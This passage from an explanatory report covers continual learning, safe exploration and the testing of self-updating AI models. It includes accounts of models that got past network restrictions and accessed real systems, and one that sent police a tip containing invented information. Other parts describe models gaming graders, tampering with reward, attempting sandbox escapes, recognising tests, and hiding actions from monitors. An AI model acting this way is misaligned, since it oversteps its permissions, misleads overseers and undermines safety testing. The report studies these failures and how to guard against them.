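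Dohare and colleagues' remedy is continual backpropagation, which adds a step to backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients. The algorithm tracks how much each unit contributes and occasionally replaces a few of the least useful with new ones. The new units have random incoming weights but at first no effect on the output, so they do no immediate harm. Ordinary training then determines whether they become useful.

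This addresses lost plasticity more than forgetting. When Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", he was relying on another idea, in which the system learns a separate step size for each weight as it goes. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights. In the two-weight example, a tiny step size for w<sub>1</sub> and a large one for w<sub>2</sub> would keep the team's lesson from affecting outsiders.

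That example supports Sutton in one respect, because weights that satisfied both lessons did exist. But his cure is still a plan, and he hopes to combine the two ideas well within the next couple of years. Javed added that developers couldn't apply the new algorithms to an existing model and would have to train one from scratch, because the model has to learn how to learn along with everything else. That experiment would be very expensive with a frontier model.

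The evidence from language models is less encouraging. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models with 5 million to 314 million weights, trained on text in several languages, eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese, which the researchers had held back as a test. This happened even when the mix of training languages stayed the same. Larger models lasted longer before declining, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. If the delay grew with the square root of size, for example, a model 100 times larger would last only ten times as long.

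Composer 2 has about 3,000 times as many weights as the largest of these models, so the result may be of little use in predicting when, or whether, a commercial model would have trouble learning. Cursor built Composer 2 by training an existing model much further, and the model still learned. These experiments also did not test Sutton's proposed cure. All the methods researchers have tried on language models leave some forgetting, but that does not refute his claim, which has not been tested at that scale.

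His big world hypothesis also suggests that forgetting is unlikely to be eliminated, because a system that keeps adapting to its own surroundings will probably have to forget some of what it knew about other surroundings. A coding assistant could safely forget a programming language that none of its customers use. But few of its customers ask for help with a crime either, so its daily work would do little to preserve its ability to refuse such requests.

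## Learning by trial and error where errors do harm

Reinforcement learning requires exploration, which means trying actions with uncertain results to learn from them. Suppose a coding assistant clears old files from a team's server with a slow command, and another command might be faster. The assistant can find out by running it, but the command might do nothing and waste a few seconds, or it might delete customers' records that nobody has backed up. The assistant could learn from deleting the records, but that wouldn't bring them back.

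Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that a learner can get from any situation to any other, as in a video game that restarts after each defeat. Under that assumption, no mistake does permanent damage. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, warn that methods designed for such environments may fail catastrophically in the real world.

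### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen and colleagues studied agents with a particular guarantee. In any environment that a computer program could describe, the agent will eventually do as well as possible from wherever it then finds itself. The researchers call such an agent asymptotically optimal. Formally, for every such environment ν, and with probability 1,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big(V^{*}_{\nu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t)\big)=0$$

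Here h<sub>t</sub> is everything that has happened up to step t. V<sup>π</sup> is the reward the agent can expect from then on under its policy π, on a scale from 0 to 1, and V* is the most it could expect under any policy. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agent at the bottom of a pit satisfies it by doing as well as any policy could from there.

Even so, the agent must take every risk to meet the guarantee. Suppose it has run a dangerous command nine times with poor results and decides never to run it again. In another possible environment, everything so far would have looked the same, but a tenth run would bring the highest reward forever. The agent can't tell from experience which environment it is in, and the guarantee covers both, so the agent has to run the command a tenth time. The same argument applies to the eleventh run. If each run has at least a chance ε of destroying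 the agent, its chance of surviving n runs is at most (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With ε at 1%, that limit is 37% after 100 runs and 0.7% after 500.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or become "incapacitated", meaning that it loses the ability to destroy itself. They prove nearly the same result for agents that need to reach the best performance only on average over time. The theorem holds for any event, including wiping a customer's server.

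The proof assumes that the true environment doesn't offer nearly the maximum reward forever, that the agent has a single life without restarts, and that it can't rule out any computable environment in advance. The proof doesn't apply to real systems, mainly because they don't meet the last condition. No commercial coding assistant comes with a guarantee covering every possible environment, and nothing in its training suggests that deleting a database for the tenth time will bring endless reward.

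The theorem also sets no time by which the disaster must happen. And a developer may want an agent to be incapacitated in the theorem's sense, as it would be in a sandbox with no way out. But if the sandbox has a weakness that the agent has some small chance of exploiting on each attempt, an agent that keeps trying everything will eventually get out.

An agent that weighs likely gains against losses can stop exploring, though it may miss something good. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. An untested action will either give a reward of 1 from some unknown time onwards or never give any. At the start, the agent estimates a 25% chance that the new action gives a reward immediately, and one try raises its expected reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed try at step 100, it estimates only about a 1% chance that the action will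 ever give a reward. Another try would lower its expected reward to 0.46 or less, so the agent stops trying the new action, even if that action would have started giving rewards at step 101.

### Why a limit on average harm permits disasters

A developer who accepts some risk can state how much. The usual formulation is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d$$

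where r is the reward at each step, c is the cost in harm, and d is the limit on the expected total cost. The developer doesn't have to decide how many points of reward an hour of damage is worth, as she would if she simply subtracted harm from the reward.

But the limit applies to an average. Suppose that cost means hours of repair work and that the limit is one hour per task. Two assistants both meet it:

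| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Repair work | 1 hour on every task | 1,000 hours on one task in 1,000, otherwise none |
| Average per task | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Variance | 0 | 999 |
| Chance of a 1,000-hour disaster in 2,000 tasks | 0% | 86% |

The developer could also limit the variance, or separately limit the probability of severe harm. A limit on that probability is harder to check, because testers need very many tasks to confirm that such harm is rare.

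A system can also meet the limit at the end of training after exceeding it for most of the training. Imagine that average repair work falls steadily from 5 hours per task to half an hour over 1,000 updates, with 100 tasks before each update. The final version causes only half the permitted one hour of repair work per task. But the system exceeded the limit for roughly the first 890 updates, and its training caused about 275,000 hours of repair work, when the limit would have allowed 100,000. Nobody has to do these repairs if the system trains in a simulator, but customers do if it learns in use.

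One common training method makes such violations almost inevitable. It subtracts λ points of reward for each hour of harm, and adjusts λ after each batch:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C-d)\big)$$

C is the average harm measured in the batch, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If λ starts at zero, the model receives no penalty for harm until the average harm has exceeded the limit.

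### What each method must know in advance

Constrained policy optimization tries to respect the limit at every update:

1. The current version performs a batch of tasks, and the trainer records the rewards and costs.
2. The trainer estimates how small changes to the policy would affect both.
3. Among the changes that keep the estimated cost under the limit, it chooses the one with the highest estimated reward. It also keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the estimates are reliable only for small changes.
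4. The new version performs the next batch.

The method takes its name from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), Zhang, Vuong and Ross proposed a simpler version that first works out the best probabilities for the actions and then fits the network to them. They report better results than earlier methods on a set of robot movement tasks. The policy may still exceed the limit during training, but they give an approximate upper bound on how far.

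The developer needs a way to measure harm beforehand, and the trainer detects a kind of harm only when it occurs. If a batch contains no example of a rare disaster, the trainer will estimate the harm from that disaster as zero. The method therefore works much better for frequent small harms, such as a robot gripping too hard, than for rare large ones.

**Blocking forbidden actions.** A shield is a program outside the policy that checks each action before it runs and blocks the forbidden ones. It can prevent even the first disaster, but only if somebody has worked out in advance which actions are dangerous. This is fairly easy for a robot arm that must stay inside a cage. It is harder for a coding agent, because the danger of a command depends on the machine it runs on and what came before. A series of steps that each look acceptable can also get past a check on single actions, as happened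 with OpenAI's long-running model.

A shield that learns to recognise danger from examples also makes errors. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, ten of them dangerous, and the shield catches 99% of dangerous actions but wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms and about ten real ones, and staff who check them all may become careless.

The shield also affects what the model learns. If an action is penalized only when the shield blocks it, training rewards the model for getting past the shield. Anthropic faced this problem in 2026 when it put a classifier into its training environments to stop escape attempts. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that engineers modified the classifier to avoid encouraging evasion, but doesn't explain how.

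**Expanding from what is known to be safe.** A cautious learner can begin with actions that its developers know are harmless and extend the range in small steps. For example, a robot arm must never hit anything with a force above 50 newtons, and at 0.2 metres per second it hits with a force of 20 newtons. If the engineers know that the force rises by at most 100 newtons for each extra metre per second, every speed up to 0.5 metres per second is safe. The arm tries that speed and measures 35 newtons, so it can now go up to 0.65 metres per second, where it measures the force again and repeats the calculation.

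The safety of each step depends on that maximum rate. If the engineers guess too low, the arm may break something on the next trial. The method also needs a sensible measure of how similar two actions are. Software often lacks one, since the command that deletes one folder may differ by a single character from the command that deletes everything. Cohen and colleagues list a related approach that suits software better, in which the agent takes only actions it can probably reverse. For example, a coding agent could edit a file if it can restore an earlier copy, but it couldn't send an email, because it has no way to take it back.

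**Letting a person veto actions.** In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a program learn Atari games and block any action that would cause a catastrophe. A second program learned to imitate the person's decisions so that it could take over. After four hours of human oversight, the system avoided all catastrophes when they were of a simple kind, and the first program still learned normally. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent failed on the same problem because of catastrophic forgetting. This probably happens because an agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe stops seeing examples of it, so later training can overwrite what it learned.

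Saunders and colleagues expected the labour to become unmanageable in harder environments. A rough formula shows why. If the imitating program needs n examples of catastrophic actions, a share q of all proposed actions is catastrophic, and a person takes τ to check each action, the oversight takes

$$H=\frac{n\,\tau}{q}$$

A person who checks one proposed action per second needs about 28 hours to find 1,000 catastrophic ones if one action in 100 is catastrophic. If only one in 100,000 is, she needs about 27,800 hours, or some 14 years of full-time work. Competent agents therefore take the longest to supervise this way, because they rarely propose anything catastrophic.

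Cohen and colleagues think a veto works best when the person can recognise the danger, but she may miss the risk in a long, unfamiliar series of actions that she would never have taken herself. Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn a lot from the result. They prove that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the chance of its handing over control falls towards zero. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert but must be someone who won't cause a disaster. No real computer could run Mentee, because it considers every computable environment, but the researchers tested an approximation in a simple simulated world with a weak mentor. The approximation did better than both the mentor and earlier agents that explore everything.

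Robot researchers have made better use of each human intervention, such as when people took over the controls to correct Physical Intelligence's robots in 2025. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method called RLIF treats the moment when a person steps in as a negative reward, so the robot can learn from it even if the person's correction is poor. Another method, HIL-SERL, stores corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience. Most of these methods still need a person to watch the robot, decide when to step in and show it what to do.

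The *UniIntervene++* system gives those three jobs to a second agent, which learns alongside the robot's policy. A person can still take over if both go wrong. The second agent could save much human labour, but it has also learned little at first, when the robot makes most of its mistakes.

**Making the mistakes in simulation.** A self-driving system can crash thousands of times in simulation without hurting anyone, but the developers have to know enough about the real danger to simulate it. If simulated roads never ice over, the car will first drive on ice with passengers inside. A language-model agent is harder to isolate, because it practices on computers much like the ones outside, and a gap in the network controls can connect the two.

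### Training runs that reached the outside world

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking hacking tests that outside evaluators use to measure dangerous abilities. A set-up error had given the models internet access, although they had been told they had none. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and that they were reckless in pursuing a narrow goal.

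Although these were tests, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its engineers added the classifier that blocks escape attempts. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

Anthropic suspects that faults in earlier training contributed to the incidents. In February it had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to please its graders, for instance by addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including tasks that rewarded cheating or didn't work. Staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated checks as false alarms.

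To test the suspicion, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated scenarios, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The original model, before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This supports Anthropic's 2025 finding that learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehaviour. The test doesn't establish what caused the July incidents, because Anthropic chose the environments for their faults and another language model simulated the results of every action.

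OpenAI had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. It had also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems. It then let each kind of work resume once it met stricter rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitors that examine the model's internal activity at every token and send anything suspicious to automated investigators. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work itself. Fortune (2026) reported that the system would automatically pause an activity if staff couldn't resolve an alert within 30 minutes.

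On 20 September, an agent in a training run was using a stored copy of the web to find information about a person who had written a blog post. When its searches failed, it got past a network restriction and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run failed to stop automatically, which left staff unsure whether it should stop at all. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

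OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also gave up training the model involved, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". A penalty can make an action rarer only after the model has tried it, so a correct reward could not have prevented the first escape. The failed searches may also have contributed to the escape. Anthropic advises evaluators to check that every task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way outside its limits.

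During the pause, OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have stopped the agent. If each layer failed once in 100 attempts and the failures were unrelated, both would fail once in 10,000 attempts. A single configuration error that affected both layers would make this much more likely.

OpenAI also had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI fixed these flaws and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. Training resumed on 1 October.

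*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again after September's pause.

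Both companies have since restricted internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages where OpenAI's agents now practise. OpenAI plans to keep them there until its safeguards justify more access, but hasn't specified what would be enough.

In October, Anthropic restricted live internet access in its internal tests after finding more cases in which models had acted on real websites. In one case, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, but a spam filter caught the tip. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped all the known cases in the company's tests. This is weak evidence that they would stop unfamiliar ones, since the engineers already knew what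 to look for.

Stored web pages can support a lot of training before release, but they are of little use to an agent that learns on the job, because it has to act on a customer's real systems to get feedback. The customer can require a person to approve actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, but this slows both the work and the learning. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 2% of them need approval, and each approval takes ten minutes, the agent will spend 200 minutes a day waiting.

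## Testing a system that keeps changing

Once an update changes a model's weights, earlier test results are evidence about a previous version, though usually a very similar one. Nobody yet knows how many updates it takes before the tested version and the current one differ in a way that matters.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. When tested, CodeBot refuses to write malicious software and knows little about exploiting security flaws. Both findings can become outdated even if nobody attacks the system. CodeBot learns more about flaws from security researchers who discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. Other users object when it refuses a request, and many have a good reason, such as testing their own company's defences. If CodeBot learns from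 whatever satisfies its users, it will gradually start giving in to anyone who objects.

Real models can also change quickly. Bach and colleagues saw refusals weaken under harmless fine-tuning. Chan mentions that someone turned GPT-OSS-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, back into a plain text predictor by training it on a small collection of web pages. Because that change was deliberate, it shows how little training is needed but not how likely such a change is in ordinary use.

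Chan argues that repeating the tests after every update would cost too much with present methods. In one of her scenarios, each of the 500 largest American companies has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce a total of 720,000 new versions a day.

### 144,000 trials a day

If a model fails on a share p of tasks, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

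$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the system produces a checkpoint every five hours, testing each one takes 144,000 trials a day. If a single trial fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 in 10,000, and testers need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back down.

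If each task takes ten minutes, 30,000 trials take 5,000 hours. A thousand copies of the model could finish them in five hours, about when the next checkpoint arrives.

The calculation assumes that the testers draw tasks independently from the mix that users will bring, and that they notice every failure. Suppose they test 300 tasks, each in 100 wordings. If all the wordings of a task succeed or fail together, the 30,000 trials count as only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100.

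Combining results from successive checkpoints doesn't solve the problem. If testers run 300 trials on each of 100 checkpoints and see no failures, they have bounded the average failure rate at 1 in 10,000. But if the other 99 checkpoints never fail, the newest could fail on 1 task in 100 without pushing the average above that bound. A more practical compromise is to run a short test on every update and a thorough one each week on a single saved checkpoint. The developer then always has a well-tested version to go back to, but users will get about 33 versions that have had only the short test before the next full one.

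### Many updates, each with a small chance of harm

An update gate also makes mistakes. Suppose 5% of updates are harmful and the gate stops four out of five of those. Then 1% of all updates are harmful and get through. The chance of at least one such update in k updates is

$$1-(1-0.01)^k$$

This comes to 29% after a week of updates every five hours, and 63% after 100 updates, which takes about three weeks.

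The formula assumes that each update has the same 1% chance of being harmful whatever happened before, but real updates build on one another and go through the same tests. If the tests can't detect flattery, for example, harmful updates may come in clusters. In the extreme case, one system in 100 would receive only harmful updates and the other 99 would receive none, so the chance of at least one harmful update would stay at 1%. Without assuming anything about independence, a developer can only put an upper limit on that chance by adding up the individual chances. For 100 updates the sum is 100%, which is no limit at all. To guarantee a chance below 5% over a year, or 1,752 updates, the developer would have to reduce each update's chance to about 1 in 35,000.

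Small losses can also add up. A gate usually allows a slight fall in the score, because a test can't distinguish a tiny decline from none. If it allows half a point per update, the system can lose ten points in 20 updates, or about four days. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) found that this problem, which drug researchers call bio-creep, occurred regularly in simulations of simple approval rules. Comparing every update with the original version limits the total loss, but the system can still lose everything it has gained since that version.

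Feng and colleagues also designed policies that limit errors over the whole sequence of updates. In simulations where the patients and the data source stayed the same, these policies controlled bio-creep while still approving most useful changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that such methods lose their guarantee when the data change over time.

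An average score can also rise when an update breaks tasks that the system had already solved. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore criticises gates that accept any rise in the average, and proposes one that compares the old and new versions task by task. If an update fixes 30 tasks and breaks 20, the average rises. But two equally good versions would produce a result at least that favourable about 10% of the time, so a gate with a 5% limit would reject the update. *SAGE* applies this test to an agent's written instructions, but it also works for weights. The gate would still accept an update that fixed 40 tasks and broke 10, even if those 10 were refusals of dangerous requests. Refusals need a separate test, so that gains on other tasks cannot offset their loss.

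### From offline tests to rollback

Developers can check a new version at several points, starting with offline tests before anyone uses it. These tests catch known faults well because the old and new versions get identical tasks. They miss whatever the test set leaves out, as OpenAI's tests missed flattery in GPT-4o. O'Reilly's *Continual Learning and Test in Production* says a fixed test set isn't enough for a model that developers retrain to keep up with a changing world, and recommends testing with live data.

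Developers can test a new version by running it alongside the old one. Both receive real requests, but users see only the old version's answers. This can reveal crashes, slow replies and bad answers to requests that no tester thought of, but not how users would react to the new version's answers. The method also works poorly for agents. If the old version edits a file that the new one would have deleted, the session continues from the edit, and nobody sees what the deletion would have led to.

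Releasing a new version to a small share of users shows how they react to it and limits the damage if it fails. Suppose a product handles a million tasks a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, which fails badly on one task in 10,000. The chance of seeing no bad failures in the first five hours is 81%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 30,000 tasks, or three days. Cursor's method needs data from each version before it can train the next, so a developer using it can't wait three days and also update every five hours.

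Monitoring continues after full release. Chan suggests classifiers that check the model's work as it happens. These include probes, which read the model's internal activity and can do about as well as a language-model classifier with a fraction of the compute. Monitors can catch faults that soon produce a recognisable signal, but not a security hole that stays hidden for a year. A probe may also become unreliable as the weights change, because it was trained on the activity of an older version. Chan notes that nobody had yet applied such classifiers to continual learning, and she doubts that they would be enough.

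If a monitor finds a fault, the developer can roll back to an earlier checkpoint. By then the number of failures is roughly

$$H=N\,s\,p\,t$$

where N is the number of tasks per day, s the share that goes to the new version, p its failure rate and t the number of days before rollback. With a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a delay of two days, there are 2,000 failures after a full release but only 20 if the new version handles 1% of the work.

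Restoring the old weights doesn't undo these failures. Payments have gone out, customers have read the emails, and deleted records are still missing. The faulty version may also have saved false notes in an external memory or produced examples that are now in the training data. A developer can reduce the damage by letting each new version take irreversible actions only after it has completed the earlier stages.

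### Accepting only updates that beat the current version

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, proposed a stricter gate. It accepts a new policy π′ only if

$$\rho_-(\pi',D_{\text{test}},\delta)\ \ge\ \rho_{\text{base}}$$

Here ρ<sub>−</sub> is a lower confidence bound on the new policy's average reward, and D<sub>test</sub> is the test data. δ is the permitted chance of error, which they set at 5%. ρ<sub>base</sub> is the score to beat, such as the current version's. Suppose the current version succeeds on 80% of tasks and a candidate succeeds on 82% of test tasks. With 400 test tasks, the candidate's lower bound is about 78.8%, so the gate rejects it. With 2,000, the bound is 80.6%, and the gate accepts it.

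Nobody has to run the candidate to test it:

1. The current policy does its work, and the system records its decisions and rewards.
2. An algorithm uses a fifth of the records to choose a candidate.
3. The other four fifths serve only to test that candidate.
4. The test gives each record more weight if the candidate would have been more likely to make the same decisions, and less if it would have been less likely.
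5. If the lower bound falls short, the current policy stays.

The weight in step 4 is a product with one factor for each decision. If the candidate is 10% more likely to make each of five decisions, the weight is 1.6. With 500 decisions it is about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup>, so a single record would outweigh all the others. The method therefore suits short tasks much better than tasks that take an agent hours.

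Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 16 squares, a simulated car that has to climb a hill, and the task of choosing advertisements, using a large company's data. On the hill task, the strictest version of the method could improve the policy after 900 attempts, while versions that rely on approximations needed fewer. Wrong approvals stayed below 0.6%. These policies were much smaller than a language model. The proof also assumes that the environment doesn't change, and "safe" means only that the average reward is high enough, so a policy that earned its reward by flattering users could pass.

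*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) later applied the rule to self-driving policies, and *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) applied it to systems of several cooperating agents.

The guarantee limits the chance of accepting a bad policy to δ for each update separately. The 2015 paper gave 2δ as the upper limit on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k updates. Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ at 5%, that limit reaches 100% after 20 updates, or about four days at Cursor's pace. The true chance may be lower, but Thomas left open whether the formula for independent updates applies, because successive tests depend on shared training data.

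A developer can fix this by spending a single allowance for error over the whole sequence. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give one such schedule, in which the k-th test may err with probability

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

These probabilities add up to at most δ, however many tests follow. The chance of ever accepting an update that doesn't improve the score is therefore at most δ, even if the attempts aren't independent. But each test must be valid given everything that came before, and the system must not be able to rewrite the tests or the record of how much of the allowance it has used.

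The later tests become expensive. If μ is the true improvement and β the chance of missing it, a simple test needs about

$$n=\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

paired comparisons. For an improvement of one percentage point, with δ at 5% and β at 20%, this gives some 203,000 comparisons for the first update and 454,000 for the hundredth. Better tests can manage with fewer. But a single live update probably improves a model by much less than a point, and a tenth of the improvement requires 100 times as many comparisons.

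Smaller tests let more errors through. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, a program went through 40 rounds of proposed changes to its settings. In 76.5% of the runs, a gate that used only eight tasks per round accepted at least one change that was harmful or made no difference.

An update can also change the conditions it is tested under, for example by changing users' habits. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) widens the margin of error to allow for this, but acknowledges that its gate for approving updates may keep rejecting them indefinitely.

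### A certified range for every weight

Instead of testing each update, a developer could work out in advance which weights are acceptable. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, require that

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\phi(\theta+\mathcal{M}(\theta,D'),\,x,\,y)\big]\le\delta\quad\text{for every new dataset } D'$$

P is the mix of cases in the old task, and φ is a penalty, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. 𝓜 is the training procedure, which turns the current weights θ and the new data into a change in the weights. In this formula, δ is the highest acceptable average penalty, not a chance of error. The condition covers every new dataset, including one that an attacker has poisoned.

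To meet it, the method finds a range for each weight such that every combination of weights within the ranges performs well enough on the old task. It does this by calculating, layer by layer, the highest and lowest outputs the network could produce. If training moves a weight out of its range, the method resets it to the nearest permitted value.

In the two-weight coding assistant, users outside the team get the standard library as long as w<sub>1</sub> is negative. A developer could certify the range from −1.5 to −0.1 for w<sub>1</sub> and leave w<sub>2</sub> free. Training on the team's requests then moves w<sub>1</sub> from −0.8 to −0.1 and w<sub>2</sub> from 0 to 1.1. Team members now get a score of 1 and outsiders get −0.1, so outsiders still get the standard library.

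The calculation uses a sample of old cases, so the developer has to allow for sampling error. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the model will learn the new task, or any behaviour that φ doesn't measure. After several tasks, the ranges that suit all of them may become too narrow for the model to learn anything new.

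The certified networks are small. One has two layers that detect image features and a final layer that recognises handwritten digits. In the experiments with larger models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified only a small classifier that takes the frozen model's output and judges, for example, whether a text is hateful, and did not certify updates to a language model's own weights. The calculated limits become less precise as networks get deeper and wider, so the early layers of a deep network may be almost frozen.

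Even on digits, the ranges could block learning. In the hardest setting, a basic version of the method reached only 20% accuracy on the second task, but it reached 73% when the researchers used sample data from that task to decide which weights to leave free. A system learning from live use doesn't have such a sample, because nobody knows what its users will ask for next.

### Limits on drift, and parts that stay fixed

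The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative discusses a looser limit, under which a model must be tested again if it moves more than some distance from the version that testers examined. The developer has to choose how to measure that distance. *RL's Razor* found that changes in the weights predicted forgetting poorly, and *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example.

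The method applies to models whose published files store each weight in four bits, as one of 16 codes. Each code covers a small range of values, and the method stores new knowledge by moving weights only within those ranges. Rounding the updated weights gives back the published file, and an operator can remove the update by subtracting it.

Small changes to a model can still ruin it. Random changes a quarter of the permitted size raised the model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between, from 11.34 to 11.39. But when the researchers forced an update from a failed training run into the same ranges, perplexity rose above two million. Successful training also lowered performance in one series of six lessons, where the model's score on a common-sense test fell 8.2 points after the first lesson. The researchers therefore don't claim that tests of the published version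 still apply to the updated one.

A limit on how much the model's answers change would be more informative, but a rare change can have little effect on an average. Suppose an update completely changes the answer to one request in 100,000, with a KL divergence of 10 on that request and zero on all others. The average KL divergence is then only 0.0001, even if that request triggers a backdoor. A developer would have to measure changes in the answers to dangerous requests separately.

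Another proposal is to separate the parts that hold safe behaviour from the parts that learn. Chan compares this to the way people hold basic principles more firmly than everyday beliefs, but she cites research suggesting that skills in a neural network depend on a broad foundation, which makes them hard to isolate. Bach and colleagues' results showed that freezing the original weights and training only added ones isn't enough. A separate filter with fixed weights would avoid that problem, but a model that learns from users' approval may find harmful answers that the filter misses.

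### Looking inside the network, and learning to recognise tests

A model may also learn to recognize when it is being tested. Formal wording and systematic questions can reveal a test, and CodeBot might become more cautious whenever they appear. This can happen without anyone intending it, because if a gate rejects versions that misbehave in tests, a version that misbehaves only elsewhere is more likely to pass. Chan warns that a model may also adapt to tests if the developer repeats them often, especially if the results affect its training.

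If a model can recognise tests, the results can greatly understate its failure rate in ordinary use. Suppose a model fails on one ordinary task in 1,000 but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will mistake 3,000 of 30,000 trials for real work, and testers will have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it recognises 99%, they will have only a 26% chance. Otherwise, they will conclude that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, when it is actually 1 in 1,000 on ordinary tasks.

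Running the new version on real requests without showing users its answers makes it much harder for the model to recognise that it is being tested, but few of these requests are the rare, dangerous kinds that matter most. Chan also suggests metamorphic testing, which changes a detail that shouldn't matter and checks that the behaviour stays the same. For instance, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws by day and by night, even after the laws change. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, but a model that helps with a crime in both English and French would pass, because it behaves consistently.

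The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that looking inside the network will make a changing model easier to test, and compares such inspection to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while its engine rebuilds itself. If researchers had identified, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, a developer could check those features after every update instead of testing the model on thousands of requests. The check might also reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed.

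Methods for finding such features assume fixed weights, and in January 2026 researchers had no mature way to follow a feature through a million updates. OpenAI's internal monitors came later, but the company hasn't shown that they keep working while a model's weights change in use. Even if the features stay intact, that doesn't prove the model is safe. Chan cites evidence that fine-tuning often adds a shallow "wrapper" around existing mechanisms, so the features for refusal could survive an update that stops the model from using them.

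The objection about recognising tests also applies to internal checks. If a gate rejects every version that fails an internal check, the surviving versions may include some with faults the check can't detect. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of the gate and using them only for occasional audits. But an audit becomes part of the training if the developer trains the model until it passes.

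## Regulation of products that learn after approval

Regulators usually approve one version of a product and expect the maker to seek approval again before making important changes. A system that updates itself every few hours can't work under that rule, because each update would be ready before the regulator had reviewed the last one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union both address this by letting the maker describe changes in advance, so that one approval can cover them.

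### The FDA's change control plan

The FDA calls this description a predetermined change control plan. US law allows one for any medical device, and changes that follow an authorised plan need no further application. The FDA's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Plans are optional, and a maker without one can apply separately for each change.

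The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the previous version of this advice, explains the three parts of a plan:

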